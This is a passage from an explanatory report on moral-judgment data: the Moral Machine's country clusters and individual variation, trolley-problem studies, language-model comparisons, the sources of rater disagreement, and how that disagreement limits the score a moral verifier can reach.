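These numbers depend on the mix of dilemmas as well as on the raters. The site later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as young people against young people, and the researchers left them out of the main results. They note that including them at equal weight would roughly halve the effect of age, even with every rater's judgments unchanged, because a choice between two young groups can't reveal a preference about age. The effects for single characters also depend on the mix. Replacing a lone adult with a cat lowered the chance of being spared by only 0.16, despite the strong preference for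 humans over pets, probably because this figure comes from the random dilemmas, where a lone character often faces a larger group and would lose either way.

Even 40 million decisions are too few to give a label distribution for every case. By the supplement's formulas, the site could generate 8,298 different age dilemmas but about 21 million dilemmas about the number of lives. Each type received roughly 6.1 million decisions, which averages to over 700 per age dilemma and about 0.3 per number dilemma. For most choices between more and fewer lives, the data can therefore show what raters do on average but not how they would split on that particular case. Raters also hardly ever saw the same dilemma twice, so the data can't directly show how often they would repeat their own answers.

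### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated all nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 raters, then used a clustering algorithm to group countries with similar results into three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and several territories with French ties.

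The published comparison of clusters is easy to misread because it uses standardized scores. For each attribute, the researchers subtracted the average across countries and divided by the standard deviation. A negative score on age therefore means that a country favours the young less than the average country does, not that it favours the old. Only the effects before standardization show whether any preference reverses. The table gives rough ranges from the axes of the supplement's country charts, so individual countries may fall somewhat outside them.

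| Preference | Effect across countries | Share of decisions | How the clusters or countries differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65–85% | Weaker in the Southern cluster |
| More lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% | Stronger in individualistic countries |
| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% | Weakest in the Eastern cluster, strongest in the Southern |
| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60–75% | Weakest in the Eastern cluster, strongest in the Southern |
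| Legal over illegal crossers | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63–73% | Similar in all three |
| Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53–63% | Stronger in the Southern cluster |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50–65% | Stronger in the Southern cluster |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | Similar in all three |
| Inaction over swerving | 0 to 0.1 | 50–55% | Stronger in the Western cluster |

The clusters' preferences differ in strength but hardly at all in direction. Awad and colleagues mention exceptions only for sex, reporting that raters favoured women in "nearly all countries". In some countries, the average preferences on sex, pedestrians and inaction are close enough to zero that a reversal would mean little.

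The strength of these preferences varies with known differences between societies. Across countries, the preference for sparing more lives has a rank correlation of 0.5 with a standard index of individualism, and the preference for sparing higher-status characters has one of 0.41 with economic inequality. The underlying shifts can be smaller than such correlations suggest. The supplement reports that a one standard deviation increase in a country's rule of law goes with a 3.4 percentage point increase in sparing legal crossers over illegal ones. If this figure refers to the effect, as it seems to, fewer than two decisions in a hundred change.

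The clusters also fit cultural regions only loosely. When Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine clusters and compared them with the nine groups on a well-known cultural map, about 59% of countries belonged to the cultural group most common in their cluster, far more than random grouping would produce. But the clustering put Vietnam and Tunisia with Britain and the United States, and Brazil with Poland and Russia. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since national samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people.

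### Variation between individuals

About 493,000 raters filled in an optional survey on their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues found that none of these characteristics changed any preference by as much as 0.1. The preference for sparing female characters was 0.06 weaker among men than among women, and the preference for sparing humans over pets was 0.09 stronger for each standard deviation of religiosity. No characteristic reversed a preference; for example, older and younger raters both favoured the young, as did conservatives and progressives. Awad and colleagues conclude that individual variation is of theoretical interest but not essential for policymakers.

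That conclusion seems too strong, because the analysis measures only the variation that six survey questions can predict. Two progressive graduates of the same age and income may still disagree about whether to spare the child or the grandmother. A quarter of the decisions went against the young, and demographics explain very little of this. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how much individuals differ after controlling for demographics.

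The worldwide figure of 74.5% for the young could arise in different ways. Perhaps 74.5% of raters always spare the younger group and the rest always spare the older one, which would be a deep disagreement about age. Or every rater might spare the younger group about three-quarters of the time and the older one when some other feature of the scene outweighs age, in which case raters might not disagree about anything. Careless clicks and misread pictures would also contribute to the minority, and the effects were larger among raters who opened the text descriptions.

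Each session contains two age dilemmas, which help show whether raters have fixed views. If they do, everyone chooses the same way in both, and about 25% spare the older group twice. If each choice is independent, with the same odds for everybody, only about 7% spare the older group twice, and 38% spare each group once. The researchers released the individual decisions, so others could check which pattern is closer to the data. Most raters presumably fall between the two.

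### Why a divided country can have a settled average

The published effects have standard errors of only 0.0008 for age and 0.0004 for inaction. A standard error measures how precisely a study has estimated an average, not how much people agree. The preference for inaction has the smaller error, although the decisions behind it split 53 to 47.

Comparing countries by their averages adds to the impression that disagreement lies mainly between nations. Suppose two equally large countries are at the ends of the rough range for sparing more lives, so that 70% of people in Country A and 80% in Country B choose the larger group in a given dilemma. Raw agreement between two people drawn at random would then be as follows.

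| Pair | Calculation | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both from Country A | 0.7² + 0.3² | 0.58 |
| One from each country | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Both from Country B | 0.8² + 0.2² | 0.68 |

Someone from Country A is more likely to agree with a random person from Country B than with a random compatriot. Nationality accounts for only about 1.3% of the variance in verdicts, and the rest is variation within each country. The example is artificial, and nationality would account for more of the variance on attributes where countries differ more. But even for the choice between humans and pets, where the most extreme countries are at about 65% and 85%, the same calculation gives only about 5%.

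A moral dataset with a separate majority label for each country would preserve little of the disagreement, because on most attributes nearly every country would get the same label.

### Objections and replies

The raters were self-selected, and those who answered the survey were mostly men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college. Awad and colleagues tested how much this mattered by reweighting the American raters to match census data on age, sex, income and education. The order and direction of the effects stayed the same, apart from the weak preference for sparing pedestrians. The researchers acknowledge that this method assumes, for example, that young women who visited the site resemble young women who did not. People who choose to answer such dilemmas may well differ from others in ways that a census doesn't record. Awad and colleagues also did not repeat the test for the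 other 129 countries.

Awad and colleagues also argue that the match between their results and known cultural differences supports the data, since random clicking would not produce it. The match is reasonable evidence that the country averages are not noise, but weaker evidence that they are unbiased, because the kind of person who finds such a website can also vary with a country's wealth and inequality. Awad and colleagues suggest in their supplement that richer people may be overrepresented in unequal countries, which might explain part of the link between inequality and sparing high-status characters.

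Another objection, made by Bigman and Gray (2020) in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, is that people appear to want lives treated unequally because the format makes them choose whom to kill. A rater who thinks that sex should make no difference still has to click on the man or the woman. When Bigman and Gray added an option to treat the two equally, most people preferred it. According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, they also objected that the original conclusion contradicts well-documented preferences for equal treatment, like those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

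Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, answered that the new option used loaded language, since few people like to reject something called equal treatment. They pointed out that when Bigman and Gray's own second study worded the option less favourably, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They also cited unpublished Moral Machine data from raters who used sliders to state how much each attribute mattered to them, which avoids the loaded wording. The drop shows that wording matters a good deal, but equality could easily remain the most popular answer. If 80% chose it under the first wording, for example, 53% to 64% would still choose it under the second.

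The size of an effect limits how much the forced choice can explain. Suppose that raters who consider an attribute irrelevant choose at random, or follow an unrelated rule such as always letting the car stay on course. Their choices then split evenly on that attribute and add nothing to its effect, so if the effect is *d*, at most a share 1 − *d* of all choices can be of this kind. That limit is 94% for inaction, so almost everyone could have been indifferent to it, but only 51% for age. If more than 51% of the same raters would have chosen equal treatment of young and old, some of them must have leaned towards the young when they had to choose.

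A person can consistently believe that a car should not be programmed to consider people's ages and that, if one of two people must die, it is worse if the child does, because the first belief is about a policy and the second is about an outcome. "Equal treatment" is also ambiguous. It could mean choosing at random, always staying on course, or counting lives without considering whose they are. Someone designing a car would need to know which meaning people had in mind.

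Awad and colleagues don't claim that the majority's answer should settle policy. They discuss a rule proposed by a German ethics commission in 2017 that prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in their data. They advise policymakers who follow this rule to expect a public backlash, without saying that they must abandon it. They also concede that their dilemmas unrealistically assume certainty about who everyone is and who will die, and that opinions may change after actual self-driving cars have killed people.

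### Trolley problems in 42 and 45 countries

The Moral Machine website also had a mode with three classic trolley problems. Members of the same team reported the results in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020). In each problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In Switch, the person diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it hits one worker. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only because the worker's body blocks it. In Footbridge, the person pushes someone off a bridge into the trolley's path.

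In every country, people accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge, with country averages of 81%, 72% and 51%. The level of approval varied considerably between countries. People rejected the sacrifice more often in countries with low relational mobility, where it is hard to replace friends and partners. The researchers suggest that refusing to sacrifice someone shows others that one can be trusted, which matters more in those countries.

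The universal part of this result is a ranking of three cases, and a moral verifier can't use it to determine whether pushing the man is wrong. If a single population split according to the averages, two random people would agree on Switch with probability 0.69 and on Footbridge with probability 0.50, which is the rate expected from coin tosses. Individuals may also rank the cases differently from the averages. The shared ranking does show that something about the cases moves people in the same direction in very different societies, which would be surprising if moral intuitions were simply local custom.

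Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma in Eastern, Southern and Western countries in a culturally diverse sample*, repeated an earlier American experiment with 27,502 people in 45 countries. They varied whether the agent uses physical force on the victim, and whether the agent intends the victim's death as a means of saving the others or causes it as a side effect. In all three of the Moral Machine's country clusters, people were less willing to accept a sacrifice that required physical force. In the Western cluster, force mattered more when the agent intended the harm. In the Eastern and Southern clusters, the evidence for this interaction was inconclusive and depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

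Bago and colleagues found no strong association between individualism and verdicts on these dilemmas. This seems slightly at odds with the Moral Machine, where respondents from individualistic countries put more weight on the number of lives. But in the Moral Machine, a driverless car with failed brakes will kill one group or the other, whereas in the trolley problems, respondents judge whether a person may kill someone who was safe. People in one culture could care more about numbers when deaths are unavoidable without being more willing to push a man off a bridge. The Moral Machine's correlation may also partly reflect who visited the site.

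### Language models and the Moral Machine

Takemoto (2024), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, used these dilemmas to compare four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, with people. The models broadly shared people's preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in other ways. The models' preferences also tended to be more extreme than people's.

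MultiTP extends the comparison to more than 100 languages. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues turned the Moral Machine's scenes into short texts, translated them, and tested 19 models on species, sex, fitness, status, age and number of lives. How closely a model matched human preferences varied significantly from one language to another, so testing only in English can mislead. But language is a rough substitute for culture. Spain is in the Moral Machine's Western cluster and most of Spanish-speaking Latin America is in the Southern one, so no single set of answers in Spanish could match both.

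*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), a larger test from later the same year, compared 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters came relatively close to human preferences, and larger open models tended to be closer than smaller ones. Newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models put too much weight on particular principles. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the rankings are weak evidence about current systems.

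These comparisons typically calculate the distance between a model's effects and the human ones, which can be misleading. On age, the human effect is 0.49. A model that always spares the younger group has an effect of 1, which is 0.51 away, while a model that tosses a coin has an effect of 0, which is 0.49 away. By this measure, the coin-tossing model is slightly closer to humans, even though the other model sides with the overall majority every time.

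A model that matches people exactly on this measure has to spare the older group in about a quarter of age dilemmas. It could do so by weighing the features that lead people to make exceptions or by picking a quarter of the dilemmas at random, and the average effect would be the same. A test could distinguish the two only by comparing the model's answers with the label distribution on individual dilemmas. The Moral Machine can supply these distributions for many choices about age but for few about the number of lives.

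## Why raters give different moral judgments

A vote count can't show whether the quarter of Moral Machine decisions that went against the young came from careless clicks, passing moods or settled convictions. A dataset's builder can reduce disagreement by screening out careless raters and rewriting vague scenarios, but real differences in values would remain.

### Carelessness and misreading

Researchers usually look for careless raters with attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them will answer correctly. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, asked people to judge six dilemmas in each of three weekly surveys. Each survey also included a fake dilemma that read like the others until the end, where it told people which answer to select. Of the 461 people in the first survey, 67 (15%) selected something else, and Rehren dropped them. Of the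 remaining people, 356 returned a week later, and 68 of those (19%) failed the second check. A dataset builder who tests raters only when hiring them may therefore miss a good deal of later inattention.

Random answers can make a settled question look contested, but they explain very little of the disagreement on questions that divide careful raters. Suppose 15% of raters answer at random and the rest answer carefully. On an easy case, where 95% of careful raters would say "wrong", two raters drawn from the whole group differ about 21% of the time, compared with just under 10% if everyone were careful. On a case where careful raters split 60–40, the random answers raise disagreement only from 48% to 48.6%.

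Adding more raters would improve only the majority label. On the easy case, a large group would almost certainly produce the same majority as a group of careful people, but the share answering "wrong" would still settle at about 88% instead of 95%.

Misreading is harder to detect, because the rater is trying to answer properly. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive English-language comments were, with "I do not understand this message" as an option. Raters in Sub-Saharan Africa chose it for about 2% of comments on average, compared with about 6% for raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe. North Americans are unlikely to understand English comments least, so people probably differ in how readily they admit to being puzzled. This makes the option an unreliable count of misreadings.

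Another approach is to look for labels that don't fit the text. In *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022), Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues scored each label in three collections of moral-theme annotations. A label scored low if the text was closer in meaning to texts with some other label than to texts with the same one. In one of their examples of a mistaken label, an annotator had marked a tweet reading "no justice, no peace" as degradation. A classifier trained without the lowest-scoring labels performed better on all three collections.

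We can't tell from the improvement how many of the discarded labels were mistakes, because Mokhberian and colleagues filtered the data before dividing it into training and test sets, which made the test easier too. The score also penalizes any annotator who reads a kind of text differently from most others, whether they are careless or hold a different view. A safer test would be to show annotators their own unusual labels and ask whether they stand by them, as Chew and colleagues did with their annotators in the logical inference task.

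### Scenarios that leave out facts

The scenario about the sister who reports her brother's false degree doesn't mention his job. Suppose half the raters picture a surgeon and the other half a shop assistant. They all think it is right to expose an unqualified surgeon and wrong to get a shop assistant sacked over a degree he never needed. The vote splits evenly, even though the raters agree about what the sister should do in each case. Stating the brother's job would remove the split, whereas asking a thousand more people would only measure it more precisely.

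Raters may disagree because they make different assumptions about facts missing from a scenario. A dataset builder can check for this by asking raters what they assumed, or by adding the missing facts and polling again. Scruples records the problem roughly, since one of its five vote options means that the voter needs more information, but raters who don't notice they've made an assumption won't choose it.

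Adding facts can also reveal disagreement that the vague version hid. Two raters might both say the sister did nothing wrong, one because she imagines the brother is a surgeon and the other because he thinks any lie to an employer should be exposed. They will disagree once they learn that the brother sells shoes.

Features of a text can partly predict how much people disagree about it. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) measured the complexity, emotional tone, vocabulary and irony of texts that annotators had labelled for moral themes or values. These features accounted for about 18% of the variation in disagreement in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, 10% in the Reddit corpus and 3% in a collection of arguments. Complexity contributed most in all three, and accounted for more than half of the explained variation for Twitter.

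These percentages don't measure the effect of missing facts. A short, readable scenario can omit the one detail that matters, and naming a theme is a different task from giving a verdict. The unexplained 82% for Twitter doesn't measure differences in values either, because most tweets had only three or four annotators. The disagreement recorded for each tweet therefore depends partly on who happened to label it, which no feature of the text could predict.

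Making a vague scenario longer may not reduce disagreement about it. Falk and Lapesa found more disagreement about texts with more sentences, but less about texts that tell a story. Perhaps extra detail reduces disagreement when it fills out a single situation and increases it when it gives readers more things to react to. If so, dataset builders should add only the specific facts that affect the verdict.

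Stricter instructions might also make labels depend less on how a text is worded. Falk and Lapesa suggest this as one reason features of the text predicted so little of the disagreement about the arguments, though those texts were also better written and less vague. The 3% figure measures how well the text predicted disagreement, not how much raters disagreed, so it doesn't show that strict guidelines reduce total disagreement. But an instruction to assume nothing beyond the text is hard to follow, because people who picture someone's brother also imagine details the text leaves out, such as his job.

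### The same rater on another day

Rehren had 241 people judge the same six dilemmas three times, with six to eight days between surveys, not counting those removed for failing an attention check. In each dilemma, someone could cause one person's death to save others. People rated whether that person should do it on a seven-point scale with "neither" in the middle. Rehren changed the characters' names each time to make the stories harder to recognise.

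Between the first and second surveys, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, and 12% did between the second and third. Nearly half of all ratings moved by at least one point. Only 6% of people changed sides on whether a surgeon should kill a patient for his organs, but 20% did between the first two surveys on whether to divert poisonous gas from five workers to one.

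People change their ratings of ordinary moral statements too, not only of sacrificial dilemmas, which are meant to be hard. Rehren reanalysed a survey in which 127 people had rated ordinary moral statements three times, with gaps of two and a half years and one year. Depending on the topic, 10% to 20% of the ratings moved to the other side of the scale. That is about as often as Rehren's own participants changed sides over a week, which suggests that momentary wavering matters more than gradual changes of opinion. The comparison is loose, because the people and questions differed.

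People also tended to move back toward their earlier ratings, which is a stronger sign of wavering. When a rating of a dilemma moved one point in one interval, it moved about 0.4 points in the opposite direction in the other, on average. This figure would be about 0.5 if everyone had a fixed opinion and varied around it only momentarily, and about zero if every change lasted. People who scored higher on a measure of open-mindedness were no more likely to change sides. Rehren concludes that good reasons don't easily explain the changes, but that these tests can't rule out that explanation.

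Rehren argues that a reversal rate of 10% to 20% is serious, because opposite judgments of the same act can't both be correct. He compares moral judgments to a box of 100 thermometers, 20 of which are faulty. You shouldn't trust a randomly chosen one without an independent check. The analogy slightly overstates the problem, since a person who changes sides may have been right one of the two times, so a reversal rate of 14% implies that at least 7% of the answers were mistaken. The dilemmas also differ enough in stability that a builder could identify the less stable ones and treat them with more caution.

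Suppose each rater has a settled answer but gives a different one 7.6% of the time, independently each time. Two answers from the same rater would then differ 14% of the time, the rate Rehren found. If the population's settled views split 80–20, its votes would split about 75–25, and recruiting more raters would not correct the difference. Asking each rater three times and keeping the more frequent answer would cut the error rate from 7.6% to 1.6%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people remember their earlier answers and some are less consistent than others.

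### Order and wording

Rehren showed each person the dilemmas in the same order every week and kept the wording the same except for the names. His reversal rates therefore leave out any disagreement caused by raters seeing cases in different orders or wordings.

*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of experiments, finds reasonable evidence that the order in which people see cases affects their moral judgments. A typical experiment gives one group the switch version of the trolley problem before the push version, and gives another group the reverse order. Order changes judgments of borderline cases but hardly affects judgments of clear ones. People also seem more willing to become stricter after an earlier case than to become more lenient. Most of these experiments had fewer than 60 people in each group, and the pattern of results suggests that some null findings went unpublished.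 According to the survey, the effect is still probably real, and its size depends heavily on which cases researchers choose.

The survey includes only one paper on wording, which tested two groups of people. Some participants read that throwing the switch would result in one person's death, and others that it would result in five people being saved. The outcomes were identical, but answers differed considerably between the two wordings in both groups. The survey also mentions research in other areas where framing effects disappeared once the problem was described more fully. Part of the effect of wording may therefore come from missing facts, if a word like "saved" leads people to imagine better odds than a word like "death".

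Experiments on disgust have received more attention than they deserve. Researchers have exposed people to foul smells, shown them unpleasant film clips or hypnotized them to feel disgust at the word "often", then asked them for moral judgments. The survey finds strong signs of publication bias and several failed replications, and concludes that the evidence doesn't support a real effect of disgust on moral judgment.

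The order and wording of scenarios can harm a dataset more when they cause no disagreement. If every rater reads the same slanted description after the same shocking case, they may all lean the same way, and kappa will not fall and may even rise. Randomizing the order turns this hidden bias into visible disagreement, which averages out as the number of raters grows. Writing several versions of a scenario and assigning them at random does the same for wording.

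### How much of the disagreement is stable

Repeat questions make it possible to separate wavering from lasting differences between people. Suppose each rater has some probability *p* of answering "wrong" on a given case, and that *p* varies from rater to rater. Then

(chance that two raters differ) − (chance that one rater differs from himself) = 2 × (variance of *p* across raters).

If everyone had the same *p*, people would disagree with each other as often as with themselves. Any additional disagreement between people comes from lasting differences among them.

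Trolley problems give a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from people changing their own answers. In the 42-country study, approval of pushing the man off the footbridge averaged 51%, so two people drawn from such a population would disagree about half the time. Rehren's participants changed sides on this dilemma 11% and then 7% of the time, which suggests that around four-fifths of the disagreement is stable. Approval of diverting the trolley with a switch averaged 81%, so two people would disagree 31% of the time. On Rehren's gas dilemma, which has a similar structure, participants changed sides 20% and 16% of the time, so instability could account for more than half of the disagreement there. These figures combine different samples and questions, and Rehren didn't count moves to or from "neither" as changing sides. Still, instability seems unlikely to explain most of the disagreement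 over the footbridge.

The statistical framework of Chew and colleagues can also separate out the match between particular raters. For the four annotators who judged each other's logical inferences as well as their own, it estimates how the chance of accepting an answer varies with four things:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Which item it was | 0.94 | 17% |
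| Who was judging the answer | 1.16 | 21% |
| Who had given the answer | 0.02 | under 1% |
| The pairing of the two people | 0.23 | 4% |
| Everything else | 3.29 | 58% |

The last row is the fixed amount of random variation that a logistic model assumes, and the shares come from adding it to the published variances. Chew and colleagues propose that if items account for most of the variation, annotators are probably all trying to reach the same answer and some items are hard. If people and pairings account for most of it, annotators more likely hold different views of what the right answer is. They conclude that their data fit the second explanation better.

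The data support that conclusion only weakly. The largest named component is how readily each judge accepted answers, which may reflect strictness rather than interpretation. The pairing component is closer to a shared point of view, but it is small, at 4%. In four of the 16 pairings, one person judged their own answers, so some of that 4% may come from people favoring their own answers. Four people is also a very small sample for estimating how much people vary. Chew and colleagues note that two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training.

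A full analysis of this kind would need a moral dataset in which every rater judges every case at least twice. Even then, stable judgments would not necessarily be due to values. Someone who always pictures the brother as a surgeon will give the same answer each week for a reason unrelated to values.

### Values and labelling habits

If raters differ in stable ways, knowing who gave a label should help to predict it. Ren and colleagues tested this on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. They trained the language model BERT to predict whether a tweet's annotator would mark each theme as a virtue, a vice or absent. They then added a layer with separate settings for each of the 23 annotators.

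In the simpler version, each annotator has three numbers per theme, which raise or lower the odds of the three answers by the same amount for every tweet. In the fuller version, each annotator has their own weights for the text's features, so two annotators can react in opposite ways to the same kind of tweet. The scores below are macro F1 on individual annotators' labels, averaged over the five themes.

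| What the model has for each annotator | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.6 |
| A constant leaning towards each answer | 66.8 |
| Separate weights for the features of the text | 72.8 |

Annotators' constant leanings alone account for 4.2 of the 10.2 points gained. Much of that seems to reflect labelling habits. Some annotators mark a theme at the slightest hint, while others leave most tweets unmarked. The model did about as well when Ren and colleagues replaced the learned leanings with a count of how often each annotator had used each answer, relative to everyone else.

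The other 6 points come from differences between annotators that depend on the tweet. These differences might come from values, since someone who cares a lot about loyalty may notice appeals to it that others miss. They might also come from an annotator's own labeling rule, such as treating all swearing as a violation of purity. Some groups of annotators also labeled entirely different tweets, so their personal weights may partly reflect the topics they were given.

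The constant leanings may also reflect values as well as habit. A person with strong feelings about purity might mark it more often everywhere, and the model would record this as a leaning. Two annotators in the corpus had similar leanings on care but opposite ones on fairness, which is hard to explain by a general eagerness to mark themes. The division into 4.2 and 6 points therefore separates simple tendencies from complicated ones, and values could contribute to both. Ren and colleagues had no information about the annotators' politics or moral outlook, so they couldn't test how much values contributed.

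Annotators can have distinctive habits even in tasks without moral content. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, examined the same four annotators of logical inference, along with four people who judged paraphrases. In the inference task, one annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others did, and another favored "contradiction". Given a single explanation, a program identified which of the four had written it from its style about 50% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. A program that used a different representation of the text and averaged over 50 labels and explanations from the same person was right 96% of the time.

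These people were easy to recognise even though judging whether one sentence follows from another has little to do with values. The 96% doesn't show how recognisable moral raters would be from their votes, because people show far more personal style in written explanations than in bare labels. Still, the result means that success in predicting individual raters is weak evidence that a model has learned their values. Stronger evidence would come from measuring the values separately, for example with a questionnaire, and checking whether they predict the labels.

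### Culture and moral outlook as predictors

For D3CODE, Davani and colleagues recruited at least 500 people in each of eight world regions. Each person rated 40 comments, then answered 36 questions about their moral concerns. The researchers used these answers to sort people with similar outlooks into six groups. They then compared how much the members of each group agreed with each other to how much they agreed with everyone else.

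Raters in the same region or with similar moral outlooks still often disagreed, which suggests that culture and moral outlook do not explain most of the disagreement. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions, and from 0.09 to 0.11 between a region's raters and everyone else. Of the six groups based on moral outlook, one whose members cared little about purity had the highest reliability of any group, at 0.18 internally and 0.12 with outsiders. In another of the six, made up of people who endorsed the moral questionnaire's statements least, members agreed less with each other (0.07) than with outsiders (0.10).

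Moral outlook therefore helps predict judgments for some groups, but most of the disagreement is among people the questionnaire puts in the same group. Region predicts judgments more consistently than moral outlook does, but no more strongly. Similarly, in the Moral Machine, survey questions about raters' backgrounds explained very little. The experiments in *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* give no good evidence that men and women judge moral dilemmas differently.

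D3CODE may make values look less important than they are. Davani and colleagues drew half of the comments mainly from those on which earlier annotators had disagreed, which lowers agreement in every group. They also asked whether a comment was offensive, and a person can find a remark offensive without thinking it wrong to make, or think it wrong without being offended. Finally, 36 general questions can't capture everything a person values. Two people with identical scores for fairness may still disagree about whether the sister owed more to her brother or to the applicants he beat.

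### Matching remedies to sources

Better instructions help most when raters disagree about what the question means. If some raters take "wrong" to mean "deserves blame" and others take it to mean "not the best option", a definition will reduce their disagreement. But instructions can also settle the moral question itself. A dataset builder who tells raters to consider only the consequences will get more agreement about the sister, because the builder has already decided how much loyalty counts.

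The table assumes that a builder tries the remedies for carelessness, misreading and missing facts before attributing any remaining disagreement to values.

| Source of disagreement | How to detect it | Would more raters remove it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless answers | Attention checks in every session | They steady the majority label but leave the label distribution too even | Discard sessions with failed checks |
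| Misreading | Questions about what happened in the scenario | Only if the mistakes are random | Plainer wording |
| Missing facts | Ask raters what they assumed | No | State the fact, or write a separate version for each possibility |
| Wavering | Ask the same raters again after a week or more | They steady the majority label but leave the label distribution too even | Combine several answers from each rater |
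| Order and wording | Give different versions to randomly chosen groups | Only if the versions vary between raters | Random order and several wordings |
| Labelling habits | Compare how often raters use each answer on the same cases | No, if the raters share the habit | Practice cases with discussion, or a correction for each rater's leaning |
| Values | Check whether separately measured values predict stable answers | No | Record the label distribution, since removing the disagreement means choosing between raters |

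## How disagreement limits the score a moral verifier can reach

Raters still disagree on some cases even with clear wording, attention checks and repeated questions. A system that gives one answer per case cannot match all of the raters on those cases. Its highest possible score depends on how evenly the raters divide and on whose answer the test counts as correct.

### One population, several ceilings

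A hypothetical test has three equally common kinds of case. The share of the population that gives the same verdict is 90% on the first kind, 70% on the second, and 55% on the third. A perfect predictor can predict these shares for every case, but not how any particular rater will vote.

Suppose the test draws one rater at random for each case and marks the predictor correct if it gives the same verdict. The predictor does best by always giving the majority verdict. With majorities of 90%, 70% and 55% in the three cases, the highest average score it can expect is (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.55) / 3, or 71.7%.

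Two randomly chosen raters agree with each other less often than one rater agrees with the majority. If a share *p* of the population holds the majority view, two raters agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which averages 63.5%.

If the test instead uses the majority label from five random raters, that label matches the population's majority 80.7% of the time. In the remaining cases, most of which split the population 55–45, the label is the minority verdict, so the test marks the perfect predictor wrong.

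| Population split | Perfect predictor matches a random rater | Two random raters match | Majority of five matches the population's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 90% | 82% | 99.1% |
| 70–30 | 70% | 58% | 83.7% |
| 55–45 | 55% | 50.5% | 59.3% |
| Average | 71.7% | 63.5% | 80.7% |

The same predictor therefore has a different ceiling for each target. The next table compares that predictor with a single random rater whose rating was not used to make the label.

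| What the test counts as correct | Perfect predictor | One random rater |
|---|---|---|
| Another random rater's verdict | 71.7% | 63.5% |
| The majority label from five raters | 80.7% | 67.9% |
| The population's majority verdict | 100% | 71.7% |

On a large test, a verifier could not score 80% against individual raters. Against labels from five raters, 80% would be just below the maximum of 80.7%, and against the population's majority view it would be 20 points below the maximum. Using 101 raters per case instead of five would raise the 80.7% maximum to about 95%, even if people's opinions did not change.

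### Beating a typical human

The perfect predictor beats a random rater by 8 to 28 points in this example without any moral insight, because it always sides with the majority. A rater in the 45% minority on a contested case gives her honest verdict and usually loses the point. She may know that most people disagree with her, and she might do as well as the predictor if the test asked her to guess the majority's verdict.

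The advantage holds for any split. The chance that two raters match, *p*² + (1 − *p*)², is a weighted average of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it can't exceed the larger of them. Raw agreement between raters is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling, although people often quote it as the ceiling.

Researchers have measured this effect on tasks outside ethics. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded 168 images with a reference explanation beside them, and a model graded the same images. The model's grades had a correlation of 0.698 with the average of the four people's grades, while each person's grades had a correlation of 0.587 to 0.657 with the average of the other three. The comparison slightly favours the model, because an average of four people is steadier than an average of three. The model could also achieve a higher correlation without judging images better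 than the people did, if its grades were less idiosyncratic.

A single "human performance" figure does not show the difference between a typical rater's score and the best possible score. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, avoid this problem by comparing models with two figures. The first is how well a typical rater's answers correlate with the average of everyone else's, and the second is the highest correlation an ideal model could reach given the noise in that average. A model that scores between the two has beaten the typical rater but can still improve.

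### The Scruples estimator

In the worked example, the population's splits are known. A real dataset has only a handful of votes per case, and the ceiling has to come from those. Lourie and colleagues developed a method for Scruples, which works as follows for the forum stories:

1. Assume that each story has an unknown label distribution, and that its recorded votes are independent draws from it. The vote counts then follow a multinomial distribution, which extends coin-tossing to more than two outcomes.
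2. Assume that the label distributions of all the stories come from one Dirichlet distribution. This is a standard probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. Its parameters, one per answer, express which answers are common overall and whether stories tend to be lopsided or evenly divided.
3. Choose the parameters that make the recorded votes most probable.
4. Update the Dirichlet distribution for each story by adding the story's vote counts to the parameters. The parameters act like extra votes, so they matter most for a story with few real ones.
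5. Imagine an oracle, a predictor that knows each story's label distribution but not the votes. Calculate its score against the recorded labels for every label distribution that the votes allow, and average the results according to how probable each one is.

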